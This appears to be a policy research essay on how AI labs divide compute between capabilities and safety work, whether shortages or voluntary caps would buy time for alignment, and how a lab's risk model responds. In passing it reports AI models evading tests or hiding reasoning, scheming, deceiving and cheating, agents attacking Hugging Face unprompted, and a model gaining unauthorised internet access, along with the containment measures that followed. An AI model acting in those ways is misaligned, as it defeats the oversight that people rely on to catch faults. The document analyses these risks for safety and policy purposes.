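Weak checks can encourage a lab to rely on a model too soon. In the earlier inequality, a lab skips a check when $v \times m > p \times h$. Plentiful chips might shorten the wait $m$, but if models get better at recognising tests or hiding their reasoning, the chance $p$ that a check finds a serious fault falls even when the faults are still there. The lab then has less reason to wait for the check.

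Some checks would benefit greatly from more compute. Carlsmith warns that if ordinary pretraining produces scheming models, researchers might have to try many other kinds of pretraining to find one that doesn't. Those experiments could quickly become very expensive, and a lab short of chips might not be able to run them. They would also be useless unless researchers could tell a scheming model from an honest one.

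## Whether slower progress would be used for alignment work

If progress slowed, a lab could use the extra time to study its models and look for better ways to align them, or to make the next model more capable. How labs divide their chips between these two kinds of work today is some guide to what they would do, though they publish little about it.

### How labs divide their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July, EconoTimes reports. The estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check.

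Some figures also exist for how labs divide their compute between research and customers. Gan collects these from Anthropic's stock-market filing and outside estimates:

| Lab | Period | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About three-quarters on research and development |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half on research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60 percent on research and development, at most 38 percent on paying customers |
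| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 27 percent on paying customers |

The rest of Anthropic's 2026 spending, at least 73 percent, covers research, model development, internal use and free users. If research uses 60 to 75 percent of the company's compute, safety uses about 4 percent of the total, based on the July estimate.

The 4 percent in Dean and Larsen's example only illustrates what a company's disclosure might look like, so it is not evidence for this estimate. It also covers all research that does little to advance capabilities, whether or not that research concerns safety.

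Six percent is far below what some outsiders want. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But some of the work in this field needs hardly any chips, so chip-hours are a poor measure of effort.

### Would a shortage squeeze safety first?

Much alignment research brings in no revenue, so it looks easy to cut. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one person's account, but it suggests that a pledge without outside checks does little to protect alignment work.

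The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a lab's compute triples every year, 20 percent of what it has today will be about 2 percent of what it has in two years.

A lab gains little by cutting safety work, because there is so little of it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, uses 4 of them for safety research, and then loses 25 units. Scrapping all its safety research would make up less than a sixth of the loss. If the lab kept all of that research, it would have to cut everything else by about 26 percent instead of 25.

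Anthropic's accounts suggest that it limits sales to customers before it limits research. The company says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and Gan infers that it keeps chips for research by selling less than customers would buy. That protects research as a whole, but nobody outside the company knows whether the safety share rose or fell as chips got scarcer, because there is no earlier figure to compare with July's.

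Some kinds of safety work are probably much better protected than others. Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace. A lab that can't sell a model until its safeguards work has a strong reason to pay for safeguards, but much less reason to pay for research on models that don't exist yet.

### Gan's model, step by step

How much the safety share matters depends on how well safety research works. Gan assumes an answer and models the consequences for one lab during a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months, with 50 percent going to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

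Capabilities research raises the level of the lab's models, written $F$, from 0 to 1. Its speed is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving that compute slows it by 29 percent. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period. The services customers get become more valuable as compute grows and models improve.

Safety research builds up knowledge, written $S$, which reduces all later danger. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

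$$\lambda = (\alpha + \beta \dot{F})\,e^{-S}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the danger of having models at the current level around for a month, and $\beta$ is the danger of each step to a higher level. Both rise as models become more capable. Slower research means more time at each level, which adds to the first kind of danger but not the second.

If safety gets a share $s$ of the lab's compute, $S$ grows each month by

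$$0.086 \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)$$

If a lab gives 5 percent of its compute to alignment work, each month of that work cuts all later danger by about 8 percent. A 20 percent share raises the monthly cut to about 12 percent. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns from the models it already runs.

Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole period gives a total $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed the probability is 75 percent, so $H$ is about 1.39. Gan then looks for the best way to increase safety research if customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the period, or about two months' worth.

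The best plan that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of the lab's chips on safety and lowers that share back to 5 percent by the time $F$ is halfway. It cuts $H$ by 49 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same cut in $H$ lowers it to 14 percent. No model arrives later, because capabilities research keeps its half of the compute throughout.

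The timing of safety work matters a lot. If the lab spends the same budget on a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the chance of catastrophe only falls to 58 percent. Early work helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces risk from then on. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

### The assumptions behind 51 percent

The 75 percent and the assumed effectiveness of safety research both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Dean and Larsen's proposal. Gan set the effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. The model therefore shows what a lab should do if a year of safety research reduces the danger by that much, but it can't show that the research works.

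In one comparison, slowing capabilities research by itself increases the total danger if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models and learns too little in the meantime.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once the lab reaches the final level, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue beyond that level, a fixed plan with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The baseline further assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, but a method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones.

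### A shortage and a cap in the same model

Gan doesn't model a chip shortage, but the equations above can roughly approximate one. The first two rows of the table are Gan's results. The other rows apply the same equations to a lab whose compute stops growing at the start of the period and to one that limits capabilities research to 15 percent of its compute.

| Lab's compute | Capabilities share | Safety share | Months to the final level | Chance of catastrophe |
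|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 50% | 5% | 18 | 75% |
| Keeps doubling | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | 18 | 51% |
| Stops growing | 50% | 5% | 32 | 63% |
| Stops growing | 50% | 2.5% | 32 | 75% |
| Keeps doubling | 15% | 5% | 25 | 58% |
| Keeps doubling | 15% | 15% | 25 | 36% |

The shortage helps somewhat if the lab keeps spending the same share of its compute on safety. If the lab halves that share, the benefit disappears, even though progress takes 14 months longer. The model probably overstates the benefit of a shortage, because it assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the number of chips.

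The cap does better than the shortage, despite causing a shorter delay. It slows research from the first month, when models are least dangerous, so more safety knowledge has accumulated by the time each later model arrives. In a shortage, supply falls further below the planned level over time. This adds nearly five months to the second half of the climb, when models are most dangerous, compared with less than one month under the cap. The cap also leaves the lab with chips it can give to safety, which accounts for the difference between 58 and 36 percent.

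A shortage also ends when chips arrive, whether or not alignment research is ready, whereas people who choose to slow down can set a condition for speeding up again. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until labs have shared safety standards.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The best-known argument for a voluntary slowdown comes from a company that would itself have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing course: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to.

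Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment work.

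The plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each lab, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

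These steps would slow labs down and let outsiders see more, but they don't reserve any compute for safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised in September to monitor their models and submit to independent audits, doesn't reserve any either. An embedded evaluator could at least report that a lab had slowed down but hadn't used the time for safety research.

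People who want to slow down also disagree about how to use the extra time. Sam Altman said OpenAI might have to pace development to give "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hospitals and banks could use that time to fix their software even if alignment research made no progress.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in first place might like a limit that preserves its lead. That is a good reason to have somebody else set and check the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

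### Limits that reserve compute for safety

The most direct way to protect safety work is to require a minimum amount of it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that American companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. The safety minimum is about six times what Anthropic seems to spend now.

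Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety work, and a company would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety work, since its rivals could read it.

Dean and Larsen's cap of 15 percent on capabilities research makes room for safety without requiring it. They give an example of a company that has moved to roughly 20 percent:

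| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Compute for other research nearly triples, but customers get most of the freed compute. A real company might give customers even more, since they pay for it. Dean and Larsen expect the cap to gain only about a year, which they think is probably too little by itself. They want governments to use that year to agree on stronger rules, so their plan sets the time aside at least as much for politics as for alignment research.

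A cap also needs a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to err toward a broad definition because they would rather restrict some harmless work than let a company relabel the work that speeds up AI.

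The broad definition closes some loopholes. Kaplan expects labs to switch to reinforcement learning under a cap on pretraining loss alone, but the broad definition counts reinforcement learning too. However, it also counts a lot of useful alignment research. If researchers find a way to stop models cheating in training, the models will probably get better at their tasks as well. A strict cap could therefore reduce the safety work that labs have the best commercial reasons to do, unless the lab gives that work priority within its 15 percent.

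Companies could also cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every kind of limit needs audited compute accounts, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough for this, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent.

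### What OpenAI did with its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training several times in 2026, never because it lacked chips. Axios reported that by the end of July Altman was saying the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

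OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. Some of these changes may have come after the September pause, which lasted only 11 days.

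These are real improvements, but most of them limit the damage from models that misbehave rather than make misbehavior less likely. 11 days is very little time for research that might reduce misbehavior. There is also no sign that OpenAI gave the idle chips to alignment researchers.

Still, the pauses probably did more for safety than a shortage of the same length would have. Staff knew what had gone wrong and had to fix it before restarting, whereas a shortage gives them no particular problem to fix.

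The interruptions also weaken the commercial case for going as fast as possible. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and notes that the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A steadier pace that avoided such failures might slow a lab only slightly overall.

### Whether rivals would use the time instead

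The main objection to a voluntary slowdown is that Chinese labs would carry on and overtake American ones. Parrack replies that America's real advantage is its ninefold lead in compute, not its lead of a few months in research. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American lab could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

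How much the American lab could give up depends on how strict the cap is. Suppose both labs now spend 64 percent of their compute on capabilities research, and only the American one cuts this to 15 percent. It would then have about 0.8 times as much compute for capabilities research as its rival and, by Parrack's ratio, its research would be about 90 percent as fast. So a cap as strict as Dean and Larsen's would leave the American lab slightly behind, while a cap of 20 percent would leave the two about level.

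Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips. Four Chinese labs of that size would together have slightly more compute than the American one, which would make the comparison worse for the United States. The comparison would improve if slower American progress left Chinese labs with less to copy, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Parrack adds that the research lead is worth little while other countries can steal American models, and that a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security.

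An unplanned shortage that affects only the United States is worse in this respect than a cap. A cap leaves the chips in American data centres, where they can serve customers, run safety research or be returned to capabilities research if a rival gets too close. If a lack of power prevents the data centres from being built, the United States loses part of its ninefold advantage and has no spare chips in reserve.
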